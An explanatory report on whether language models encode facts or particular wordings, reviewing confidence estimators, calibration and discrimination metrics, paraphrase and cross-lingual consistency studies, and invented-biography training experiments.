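# Do language models learn facts or wordings? Equal confidence across paraphrases as a test

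## Facts, phrasings and measures of confidence

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text, and it picks up facts in the process. For example, a model given "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest", an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can recall from its weights alone, without looking anything up.

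How that knowledge relates to wording is less clear. "Paris is a city in France", "Paris is a French city" and "Paris est une ville de France" all state the same fact. A person who reads both languages and is sure of the English sentences will not doubt the French one. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) argued that a model that has learned a fact robustly and accepts one phrasing of it should accept the others too. They found many facts for which models did not.

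### A fact and the sentences that state it

Mahaut and colleagues define a fact as a piece of information that accurately represents a state of the world. They consider only minimal facts, such as "The Louvre is in Paris", and not combinations of facts, such as "The Louvre is in Paris, which is in France". Many phrasings can state the same fact, differing only in surface features such as word choice, word order or language. A model might encode the fact as a stable abstraction that does not depend on these features, or it might have memorised some sentences that assert it. In either case, it would complete a familiar sentence correctly.

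In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained models on made-up facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". A model that has learned the sentence can recite it, but one that knows the fact can also work out that a Zorvathine vessel would not stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

A raised probability for a sentence is weak evidence that a language model can use the fact the sentence states. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts one after another and tracked the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that it gave to a standard sentence for each. Where they had trained by repeating one statement, they found 54 cases in which the final model failed every test question about a fact. In the median case, the sentence still kept 69% of the rise in log-probability from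 training. The evidence is weak whether the remaining rise reflects knowledge the model can no longer reach or only familiarity with a string of words.

### What the probability of a sentence measures

At each step of training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into the continuing training of OLMo, an open model, and measured the probability of short target phrases after every update. Each exposure raised the probability, which then fell as training moved on to other text. The model acquired knowledge by accumulating these small gains, minus what it forgot between exposures. The immediate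 gain was largest when the phrase completed the exact sentence from the passage, smaller when it completed a paraphrase, and smallest when the model had to combine several sentences.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves along an S-shaped curve as model size increases and as a topic appears more often in the training data.

The training target is always the exact next token, so the procedure never scores a fact apart from its wording. For a sentence with a single meaning, one can split the probability in two:

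P(sentence) = P(claim) × P(wording | claim)

Suppose a model gives the claim that Paris is in France a probability of 0.9 in some context. If it puts 10% of that on "Paris is a city in France" and 2% on "Paris is a French city", the sentences get 0.09 and 0.018, a fivefold difference even though both make the same claim. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) give a related formula that splits a string's probability into the probability of its message and the probability of expressing that message with or without grammatical errors. For simplicity, they count the choice between "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as part of the message, so their formula isolates grammar but leaves wording mixed with meaning.

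P(claim) is the chance that a text makes the claim at this point. That chance depends on what people choose to write, so even P(claim) is not quite a measure of confidence. One sentence can have a higher probability than another without being more likely to be true. Hu and colleagues note that a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", simply because fewer messages concern anyone called Cordelia.

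### P(True) and P(I know)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two quantities meant to measure confidence more directly. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Mahaut and colleagues apply it to any statement, so "Paris is the capital of France" should get a high P(True). P(I know) takes only a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and represents the model's confidence that it will answer correctly.

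Facts about the world determine whether a high P(True) was right, whereas P(I know) is a forecast about the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues check that forecast against the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. Luck can inflate that share. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random. Mahaut and colleagues more simply check whether a single answer, built by taking the model's most probable token at each step, is correct.

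"P(True)" is also the name of a prompting method that Kadavath and colleagues used to estimate the quantity. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and took the probability the model assigned to "(A)". This report uses "P(True)" for the quantity and "the P(True) prompt" for the method.

### Five groups of estimators

No one can observe either quantity directly, so an estimator produces a number, the confidence score, as a proxy. Mahaut and colleagues sort the existing estimators into five groups.

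| Estimator | What it reads | What it needs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Activations inside the model | Access to the weights; labelled training examples | P(True), P(I know) |
| Sequence probability | Average log-probability of the tokens in a text | Token probabilities, or enough samples to estimate them | P(True), P(I know) |
| Stated confidence | The confidence level the model writes when asked | A prompt, and a model that follows it | P(True), P(I know) |
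| Probability of a "yes" token | The probability of "Yes" after a question about truth or knowledge | A prompt; token probabilities or samples | P(True), P(I know) |
| Agreement among sampled answers | Several answers to the same question | Repeated sampling; a way to compare answers | P(I know) only |

A trained probe is a small classifier. The one Mahaut and colleagues built for P(True) has three layers and takes its input from the language model's 24th layer. They trained it on about 54,000 statements, half of them true ("Victor Hugo was born in France") and half false ("Victor Hugo was born in China"). For P(I know), the labels record whether the model answered each question correctly. The argument for probes is that a model's internal activations may depend less on phrasing than its output does. But a score that changes between two phrasings may reflect the probe's training data as well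 as the model's knowledge.

Sequence probability takes the least computation and is the most sensitive to wording. Averaging over tokens stops long sentences from scoring low just because they are long, but it doesn't correct for rare phrasings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Surface Form Competition*. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because people seldom write the correct answer that way. For P(I know), Mahaut and colleagues average over the tokens of the question, which measures how improbable the question is under the model.

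Researchers measure stated confidence by asking the model for it. In their experiment, Mahaut and colleagues asked for a confidence level from 1.0 to 10.0. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, point out that this method works for any model that outputs language, even if its internals are closed. Confidence expressed in words is riskier to use than confidence expressed in numbers. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models rank probability words in roughly the same order as people do, but rate both the negative and the positive ones higher than people do.

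The "yes" token method puts a similar question to the model but ignores what it writes in reply. Mahaut and colleagues prompt with "Is the following statement true", offer Yes, No and Maybe, and take the log-probability of "Yes". Because the reply is a single token, its probability isn't split among different wordings, but the wording of the statement in the prompt can still affect the score. The P(True) prompt is a method of this kind. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples it was poorly calibrated and gave typical answers a score near 50%. Adding examples improved it, and on short-answer tasks, so did showing the model several of its own sampled answers.

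Self-consistency measures confidence by how well a model's sampled answers agree, on the assumption that a confident model will keep giving the same answer. Mahaut and colleagues draw ten answers per question and average their pairwise agreement. The answers have to be compared by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy (a measure of spread) is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but 0.33 if the two Paris answers count as one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed this idea into a detector for confabulations, meaning answers that are wrong and arbitrary.

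Confidence consistency is how little a model's confidence score changes across equivalent phrasings of one fact. It is easy to confuse with self-consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer when it is sampled repeatedly on the same question. A model that answers "Rome" ten times out of ten has perfect self-consistency, even if it would answer a reworded question differently.

### Calibration, AUROC and AUPRC

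A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that nine in ten answers scored at 90% are right. It discriminates well if true statements get higher scores than false ones, whatever the exact values.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose an estimator gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false statements scores of 0.8 and 0.3. The true statement has the higher score in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

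The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPRC, measures how free the top of the ranking is of false statements. It is calculated by taking the share of statements that are true from the top of the list down to each true statement, then averaging those shares. In this example the true statements rank first and third, so the shares are 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 3, which average to 0.83. Chance level for AUPRC is the share of true cases in the data. It is 0.5 in this example and on Mahaut and colleagues' balanced set of statements, but only 0.11 to 0.27 on their question set, where models mostly answered wrongly, so an AUPRC of 0.4 would be respectable on the questions but poor on the statements.

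To measure calibration, we can split the same four scores into an upper and a lower pair. The upper pair averages 0.85 and half of it is true, so the gap is 0.35. The lower pair averages 0.45 and is also half true, so its gap is 0.05. The mean gap, 0.20, is the expected calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues compute it with ten groups of equal size. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the ranking, so both areas stay the same, but the calibration error rises to about 0.44.

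Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(I know) classifier only on trivia, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic questions. However, its calibration was often poor on tasks outside its training, with scores mostly too low. Wording can also harm calibration. Their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but the researchers would not expect this if the model could not see the options, because probability would then spread over variants such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

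All these measures describe a whole set of statements. To see whether a model treats one fact the same way across several wordings, one has to score each wording and measure how much the scores vary, for instance by their standard deviation.

### Making equivalent phrasings and checking them

Such a test needs sentences that mean the same thing, and researchers usually have a language model write them. Mahaut and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for ten paraphrases of each statement or question, telling it to change words or syntax without adding or omitting details. One paraphrase of "The Munsters was originally aired on Bravo network" was "The Munsters was first shown on Bravo".

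Mahaut and colleagues then removed duplicates and checked the remaining paraphrases for two-way entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Paris is a large city in France" entails "Paris is a city in France", but not the reverse, so the two are not equivalent. A classifier trained for natural language inference labelled each ordered pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and a paraphrase was kept only if both directions were labelled entailment. About eight in ten passed. For translations into French and Polish, they instead read a sample of 100 and found almost no errors.

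Evidence on the classifier's reliability is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues, who use the same kind of check to group sampled answers, labelled 300 of them by hand and found the check right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. But Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that classifiers of this type gave a mean similarity of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris."

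Errors in checking paraphrases can bias a test of confidence consistency in opposite directions. If the check rejects valid but distant rewordings, only those closest to the original remain, which probably makes scores look steadier than they are. If it accepts a rewording that changes the meaning, a reasonable difference in confidence looks like a fault. For example, Mahaut and colleagues give "In what metropolis did Louis Renault make his appearance?" as a paraphrase of "In what city was Louis Renault born?", and a model could reasonably have lower confidence when answering the reworded question.

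Researchers use these tools to support three views. Mahaut and colleagues hold that a model that has robustly learned a fact should be equally confident in every equivalent phrasing of it, and that unequal confidence suggests excessive reliance on surface features. Experiments with controlled training data support a second view, that models can learn a fact and not just a sentence, provided the data states the fact in varied ways. The third, sceptical view is that equal confidence does not show that a model has learned a fact, since an estimator that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would also be perfectly consistent.

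## The case for equal confidence as a test of robust learning

Mahaut and colleagues make their case for the test in three steps:

1. To learn facts robustly and hallucinate (produce plausible false statements) as little as possible, a model has to build stable abstractions over varied evidence in its training data.
2. If a model has built a stable abstraction of a fact, it will have equal confidence in equivalent phrasings of that fact.
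3. So if a model has unequal confidence in equivalent phrasings, it relies too heavily on surface features.

Step 2 assumes that equivalent phrasings differ only in surface features. If the encoding doesn't depend on those features, the model's confidence should not differ between phrasings. For example, a model with a robust encoding of the capital of France should give the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the name of the French capital city?"

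However, a model's confidence also depends on whether it interprets the question correctly. One paraphrase in Mahaut and colleagues' data uses the idiom "first see the light of day" to ask in which city Louis Renault was born. A model could have a stable record of his birthplace but not recognise that the idiom refers to birth. Its confidence would then drop because of its grasp of English, not how it encodes the fact.

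Mahaut and colleagues present step 1 as a hypothesis and step 2 as an expectation. Their experiments apply both steps but don't test them. A test of step 2 would need independent evidence that a model had abstracted certain facts, and would then check whether its confidence in them was steady across paraphrases.

Step 3 follows if step 2 is true, because "if confidence is unequal, there is no abstraction" is the contrapositive of "if there is an abstraction, confidence is equal". The converse, "if confidence is equal, there is an abstraction", does not follow. A model might be equally confident in eight phrasings because it memorised all eight. Suppose a model has abstracted 50 of the 100 facts in a test, and is equally confident across phrasings for all 50 and for 20 of the others. Then 70 facts would pass, including 20 that the model had not abstracted.

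Using the test to find faults or to certify knowledge requires assuming that the confidence score measures the model's confidence. A probe that reacts to wording could give unequal scores to paraphrases even when the model is equally confident in them, and an insensitive estimator could miss a real difference. So unequal scores show that either the model lacks a stable abstraction or the estimator has mismeasured its confidence.

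### Equal probabilities for equivalent claims

Probability theory gives a separate reason to want equal confidence. A claim can't be more probable than any claim it entails, so two claims that entail each other must have equal probabilities.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) describe a way to apply this to language models. They take a list of basic facts, such as "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe", and call each way of marking them true or false a "world". They treat the model as a mixture of worlds, each with a probability. Suppose the worlds in which Paris is in France have a total probability of 0.9. "Paris is a city in France" and "Paris is a French city" are both true in exactly those worlds, so both should get 0.9.

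Someone who breaks this rule can lose money. For example, they might pay 90 cents for a bet that returns one euro if "Paris is a city in France" is true, and sell the same bet on "Paris is a French city" for 40 cents. The payoffs cancel out, so they lose 50 cents whether or not Paris is in France.

The norm of equal confidence across paraphrases is broader than Mahaut and colleagues' argument. It also applies to facts a model has never learned, since a model that doesn't know where Renault was born should be equally unsure under every phrasing. Unequal confidence is therefore a fault whatever its cause, but it doesn't by itself show that the cause is a missing abstraction.

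The norm also applies only if the phrasings are equivalent. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes this requirement in its paraphrasing instructions: "same truth conditions, no new sub-questions". Even then, what follows from a sentence may depend on what else the model treats as true. As Wu and colleagues point out, "Paris is in a European country" implies that France is a European country only for a model that has also learned that Paris is in France. Likewise, replacing "Paris" with "the French capital" could reasonably change a model's confidence only if the model hasn't learned that they are the same city.

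### From filling in blanks to comparing wordings

Early tests of factual knowledge required a model to succeed on only one wording of a fact. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, which stores facts as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". The largest set of facts in their test, LAMA, was about 34,000 triples from a collection called T-REx, with one hand-written template per relation. BERT-large, a model trained to predict hidden words, ranked the correct word first for 32.3% of these triples, and for 74.5% of those with one-to-one relations such as "capital of".

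Petroni and colleagues found that, for some relations, their results depended on which template they used to ask for the same information. They therefore argued that their figures were a lower bound on what the models knew. On this view, a model that succeeds with one wording has the fact, and its failure with another wording shows only that the query was poor. Mahaut and colleagues instead count that failure as evidence about how well the model has learned the fact.

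Petroni and colleagues also measured how much wording mattered. They took up to 100 facts per relation, found ten Wikipedia sentences expressing each fact, and hid the object in every sentence. The two BERT models and one version of ELMo, an older model, varied least in how highly they ranked the correct word. These were also the models most likely to have been trained on the test sentences, so memorisation could explain the result just as well as abstraction could.

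Mahaut and colleagues credit Petroni and colleagues with the hypothesis that a model's factual knowledge may come from abstracting over its training text. Petroni and colleagues did not put it in those terms, and they cautioned that BERT might have learned only which subjects and objects tend to occur together.

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) mainly measured whether a model's answers stay the same when a prompt is reworded. Their benchmark, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, with two to twenty patterns for each relation. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" use two patterns for the same relation. Graduate students checked 156 candidate paraphrases and agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases.

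ParaRel's consistency score is the share of pairs of patterns for which a model gives the same top answer. Suppose a relation has eight patterns, which make 28 pairs. If the model answers "Showtime" for six patterns and "NBC" for the other two, 15 pairs agree on "Showtime" and one on "NBC", so consistency is 16 out of 28, or 57%. Elazar and colleagues made the task easier by letting models choose only among the possible answers for a relation, such as the television networks in the data. They scored consistency on the 31 relations for which a subject has just one correct object.

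| Model | Correct with the standard pattern | Same answer for a pair of patterns | Correct with every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

The models did much worse when they had to be right with every pattern. BERT-large was right with at least one pattern for 65.7% of facts, but with all of them for only 29.5%. Depending on how strictly one defines knowledge, the same model knows two thirds of the facts or fewer than a third. (Elazar and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT to be more consistent, which raised its score by about six points on relations outside that training.)

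Some of the results support the idea that models answer more consistently across paraphrases when they know the fact. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on facts it got right with at least one pattern and 48.1% on facts it never got right. Accuracy and consistency were also strongly correlated, at 0.67 to 0.82 depending on the model. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because two correct answers to the same question always agree.

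The converse fails because a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent but has learned nothing about any individual subject (last row of the table). BERT-large could also be consistently wrong, as when it named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger in all three phrasings that Elazar and colleagues give as examples.

Consistency did not rise steadily with training data either. Elazar and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Accuracy rose at each step, from 11.2% to 38.0%, but consistency fell from 37.1% to 29.8% before rising to 31.5% and then 50.6%. The smallest version had far fewer parameters, which may be why it was more consistent than the next two despite being less accurate.

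Elazar and colleagues also took the last layer's activations at the blank and grouped similar ones together. Sentences with the same pattern mostly grouped together, even for "capital of", where BERT-large gave the same answer for 92% of pairs. If the activations mainly encoded knowledge about the subject, sentences about the same country should have grouped together instead. So a model can give consistent answers even when wording dominates its activations. If the model has a stable abstraction, it must be a fairly small part of what the last layer encodes.

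ParaRel records only whether the top answer changes between paraphrases. A model could keep answering "Showtime" while the probability of that answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5, or it could switch answers because two TV networks were almost equally probable. Mahaut and colleagues noted that earlier work on consistency had not examined degrees of confidence.

### How much confidence varied between paraphrases

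Mahaut and colleagues tested eight open models: Falcon with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral, each in both a base version and one tuned to follow instructions. They drew their statements from the T-REx facts that Petroni and colleagues had used, with an average of about eight paraphrases each after filtering.

The researchers measured P(True) with a trained probe because it had separated true statements from false ones best. On the original wordings, its AUPRC was roughly 0.87 to 0.96 in the seven models for which they also tested it on other data, an average of 0.3 higher than that of sequence probability. They did not retrain the probe on the paraphrases, so those wordings were new to it.

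For each fact, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores across its paraphrases. Every model had many facts whose scores varied little or not at all, which they took as a sign of stable encoding. Each also had many facts whose scores varied strongly, with standard deviations up to 0.5 and, for a very few facts, 0.7. They give no percentages for either group.

For example, a probe might give eight phrasings of one true fact the scores 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94, 0.40, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.35. The mean is 0.80 and the population standard deviation is about 0.25. A filter that accepts statements scoring above 0.5 would accept this fact in six phrasings and reject it in two. Someone who tried only one phrasing would probably conclude that the model was sure of the fact.

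The values near 0.7 are odd because, if scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation calculated this way can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when half the scores are 0 and half are 1. A common alternative formula, which divides by one less than the number of scores, can give 0.71, but only for a fact with two phrasings, one scored near 0 and the other near 1. With eight phrasings, its maximum is 0.53.

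Filtering may have left a few facts with only two phrasings. But Mahaut and colleagues call their scores "normalized" without explaining how, and the description of their code on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of scientific software, lists a script that computes a "normalized standard deviation". If they divided the standard deviation by the mean, for instance, scores averaging 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.14 would give 0.7. The finding that some facts vary much more than others probably still holds, but we shouldn't read 0.5 as a change of a particular size in the model's confidence.

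Falcon-7B-Instruct varied most, and a model that Mahaut and colleagues call "Mistral-7b-v0" varied least. The steadiest model was apparently not the most accurate, since they also write that "Mistral-7B" gave the fewest correct answers on PopQA, a set of 14,000 short questions about people, places and other entities. It got 14% right, compared with 23% for Falcon-40B-Instruct, the best model.

Both names probably refer to the base version of Mistral 7B, although Mahaut and colleagues don't say so. The claim that this model knew least has a bigger problem. When an estimator can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the share of correct answers among those it accepts equals the model's overall accuracy. Mahaut and colleagues' figures for stated confidence show this flat pattern, at 12% for Mistral 7B and 7% for Falcon-7B-Instruct. By this measure, Falcon-7B-Instruct was both the least accurate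 and the least steady model, as their view would predict. The paper's evidence on whether steadier models know more is therefore inconsistent.

### Why the ranking held steady while single facts did not

Mahaut and colleagues also asked whether paraphrasing made the estimators worse at separating true statements from false ones. They made ten versions of the dataset, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase of every statement, and calculated AUPRC for each version. They report absolute variation of 5% to 10% and judge all the methods robust. The P(I know) probe varied most, with a standard deviation of at most 3 percentage points.

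Scores for individual facts can still swing widely. Suppose all 6,800 true statements in the test set behaved like the example above, with two low-scoring phrasings out of eight. Each random version of the dataset would contain about 1,700 low-scoring true statements, give or take about 36. A different group of statements would score low each time, but AUPRC would hardly move, because it depends only on how many true statements rank below false ones and how far down they fall.

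Some changes in score don't affect the ranking. If a true statement drops from 0.95 to 0.70 and every false statement scores below 0.70, the true statement still ranks above all of them.

If AUPRC is stable, a developer can expect a filter to catch about the same number of false statements however people phrase them, but a user can't tell from AUPRC whether rewording a particular fact would change how the filter treats it.

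### French and Polish

Translation changes almost every surface feature at once, which makes it a harder test than paraphrasing. Mahaut and colleagues translated the T-REx statements into French and Polish and scored them with the same probes, trained only on English. The probes still separated true statements from false ones reasonably well, with an AUPRC of 0.73 to 0.91 in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish.

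They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the scores for the same statements in different languages. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the statements in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | English and French | English and Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.79 | 0.44 |
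| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The larger models did better, especially in Polish. Mahaut and colleagues describe the Falcon 40B results as highly robust multilingual behaviour.

A high correlation is weaker evidence of equal confidence than it looks. If every French score were 0.2 lower than the English one, the correlation would still be 1. Also, half the statements in the test set are false. If the correlations cover true and false statements together, a probe that sorted true from false perfectly in both languages, but ordered the statements at random within each group, would get a correlation of 0.75. Most of the correlations for the 7-billion-parameter models are below that, and the highest ones for the 40-billion-parameter models are well above it.

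Mahaut and colleagues also ran a Friedman test, which ranks the three language versions of each statement by confidence and checks whether one language tends to score higher than the others. The differences were statistically significant for every model. With thousands of statements, though, even a small but regular difference between languages is enough to reach significance, so the test shows that confidence differed but not by how much. Mahaut and colleagues conclude that scores across languages are linked, but that the link is "not fully systematic".

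A model that scores a fact consistently across paraphrases may still score it differently in another language. Mistral 7B varied least across English paraphrases, but its English and French scores correlated at only 0.67, compared with 0.90 for Falcon 40B. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the 7B Mistral models were the only ones without explicit exposure to French in training. A person who reads little French might also doubt a French sentence that states a fact they know.

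### Newer models

Research on newer models has mostly compared answers instead of probe scores. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues reported testing 16 models on six benchmarks and another 10 on one. They put a neutral sentence before each question and left the question unchanged. For example, they told a model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then asked which EP Rosalía released in 2019.

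They drew 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, and calculated

C3 = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. If a model gives one answer 27 times out of 30 without the added sentences and 26 times with them, its C3 is high. It would be much lower if the model gave that answer only 10 times with the added sentences.

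Wu and colleagues then compared C3 with self-consistency (the same question repeated) and agreement across paraphrases, to see how well each separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives the AUROC for each, averaged over the 16 models.

| Benchmark | Same question repeated | Paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (facts in longer texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
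| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

Answers that stayed the same across contexts were more likely to be correct, as one would expect if models give steady answers about facts they have learned well. Consistency predicted correctness well for arithmetic and for facts in longer texts, but only slightly better than chance for statistics questions. Within the Llama and Mistral families, the relationship was generally stronger in larger models.

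The results in the paraphrase column are less encouraging for the test. On all six benchmarks, agreement across paraphrases predicted correctness slightly worse than agreement across repeats of the same question. It should have predicted better if sensitivity to wording were an especially good sign of poorly learned facts. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to paraphrases that change the meaning and to models that stick to the same wrong answer. The second explanation fits the calibration results on SimpleQA, where models often gave the same wrong answer across paraphrases, and paraphrase agreement had an average calibration error of 0.41, compared with 0.17 for C3.

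Even a high C3 score did not always mean that a model knew the answer. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by average accuracy and average C3, and labelled those with low accuracy and high C3 "biased" because the models kept giving the same wrong answers. Some of these questions formed a cluster in statistics. They labelled questions with high accuracy and low C3 "brittle", and suggest that models may get these right by matching surface patterns. Mahaut and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis, but they base it on changes in confidence when statements are reworded, while Wu and colleagues base theirs on changes in answers when context is added.

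In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They always took the model's most probable output so that random sampling could not cause differences between answers. A language model and an entailment classifier both had to accept each paraphrase. People who checked about 1,250 pairs judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset.

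Like Mahaut and colleagues, Faghih and colleagues found that totals stayed stable while results on individual items changed. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, and 38.4% when they scored each question by its most common result across all phrasings. The two ways of scoring gave different results for 13.9% of questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. For 29.7% of questions, at least two phrasings led to different results.

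*Say It Another Way* (2025), an audit of older and smaller open models, also found that paraphrasing barely changed overall accuracy. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Gemma3-12B scored 82.5% with the original questions and 82.0% or 81.4% with two kinds of paraphrase. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its accuracy fell slightly more, from 56.7% to 55.5% or 54.3%.

Faghih and colleagues' rates need careful interpretation because, on the factual benchmarks, they classed answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model that answers one phrasing wrongly and declines to answer another therefore counts as having changed. Qwen-3 1.7B changed its result on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions but answered only 1.1% of the originals correctly, so most of its changes must have been between wrong answers and refusals. These are still inconsistencies, but they provide little evidence about whether the model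 had learned the facts.

The models answered far more questions correctly with at least one phrasing than with all of them, as Elazar and colleagues had found with BERT. In some cases, counting a question as correct if any phrasing got the right answer added 30 percentage points to a model's accuracy. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the models often have knowledge they fail to retrieve reliably. Luck could account for part of the gap. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of nine phrasings would be right at least once 61% of the time, if its guesses were independent.

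They also tried to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but wrong answers often increased by much more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the main effect was that it declined fewer questions. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence for hidden knowledge, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong answers hardly changed.

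Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, with and without long written reasoning before the answer. Averaged over the four benchmarks, both larger size and reasoning improved consistency, but neither eliminated inconsistency. The newest models in the study came out in 2025, so current systems may vary less.

On SimpleQA alone, however, the most consistent model was Qwen-2.5 7B, which changed its result on only 1.8% of questions. It declined to answer about 97% of the questions and answered fewer than 1% correctly.

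## The case that varied evidence teaches models the fact and not the sentence

Mahaut and colleagues hypothesize that models form stable abstractions from varied evidence, but this is hard to test on models that are already trained. A model trained on the web might correctly answer where Abraham Lincoln was born because it learned the fact from a biography, or because its training data included that exact question and answer. Several groups have therefore trained models on invented facts, which lets them control every training sentence about each fact.

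### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew the first five at random and independently, so knowing someone's university gives no general clue to their employer. The work city was always where the employer had its headquarters. They then gave each person a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per attribute, and chose each sentence's template from about 50. One biography starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and ends with her job at Meta in Menlo Park.

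The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small language model (124 million parameters) from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people.
2. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. They asked the same six questions about the other half, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

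Step 2 teaches the model how to answer such questions. Since it includes no questions about people in the other half, the model can answer the questions in step 3 only with what it learned from the biographies.

With one biography per person, the model learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But after fine-tuning on questions about half the people, it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. It got 33% of the birth dates right, which leaves an average of about 5% for the other five attributes. A larger model, with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed.

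The 9.7% comes from a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, so the loss of earlier learning that fine-tuning can cause probably doesn't explain the failure.

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the rest of the experiment the same.

| Biographies for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
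| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Training on five biographies per person improved the model's performance without more exposures to each person. Every condition ran for 80,000 steps, so the model trained about 540 times on a person's only biography, or about 108 times on each of five. This is the clearest evidence that variety itself matters, not just the number of exposures.

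However, putting the same sentences in five orders helped more than rewording them five times in one order. If Mahaut and colleagues are right that abstraction depends on varied evidence, the evidence has to vary in the context in which a fact appears as well as in its phrasing.

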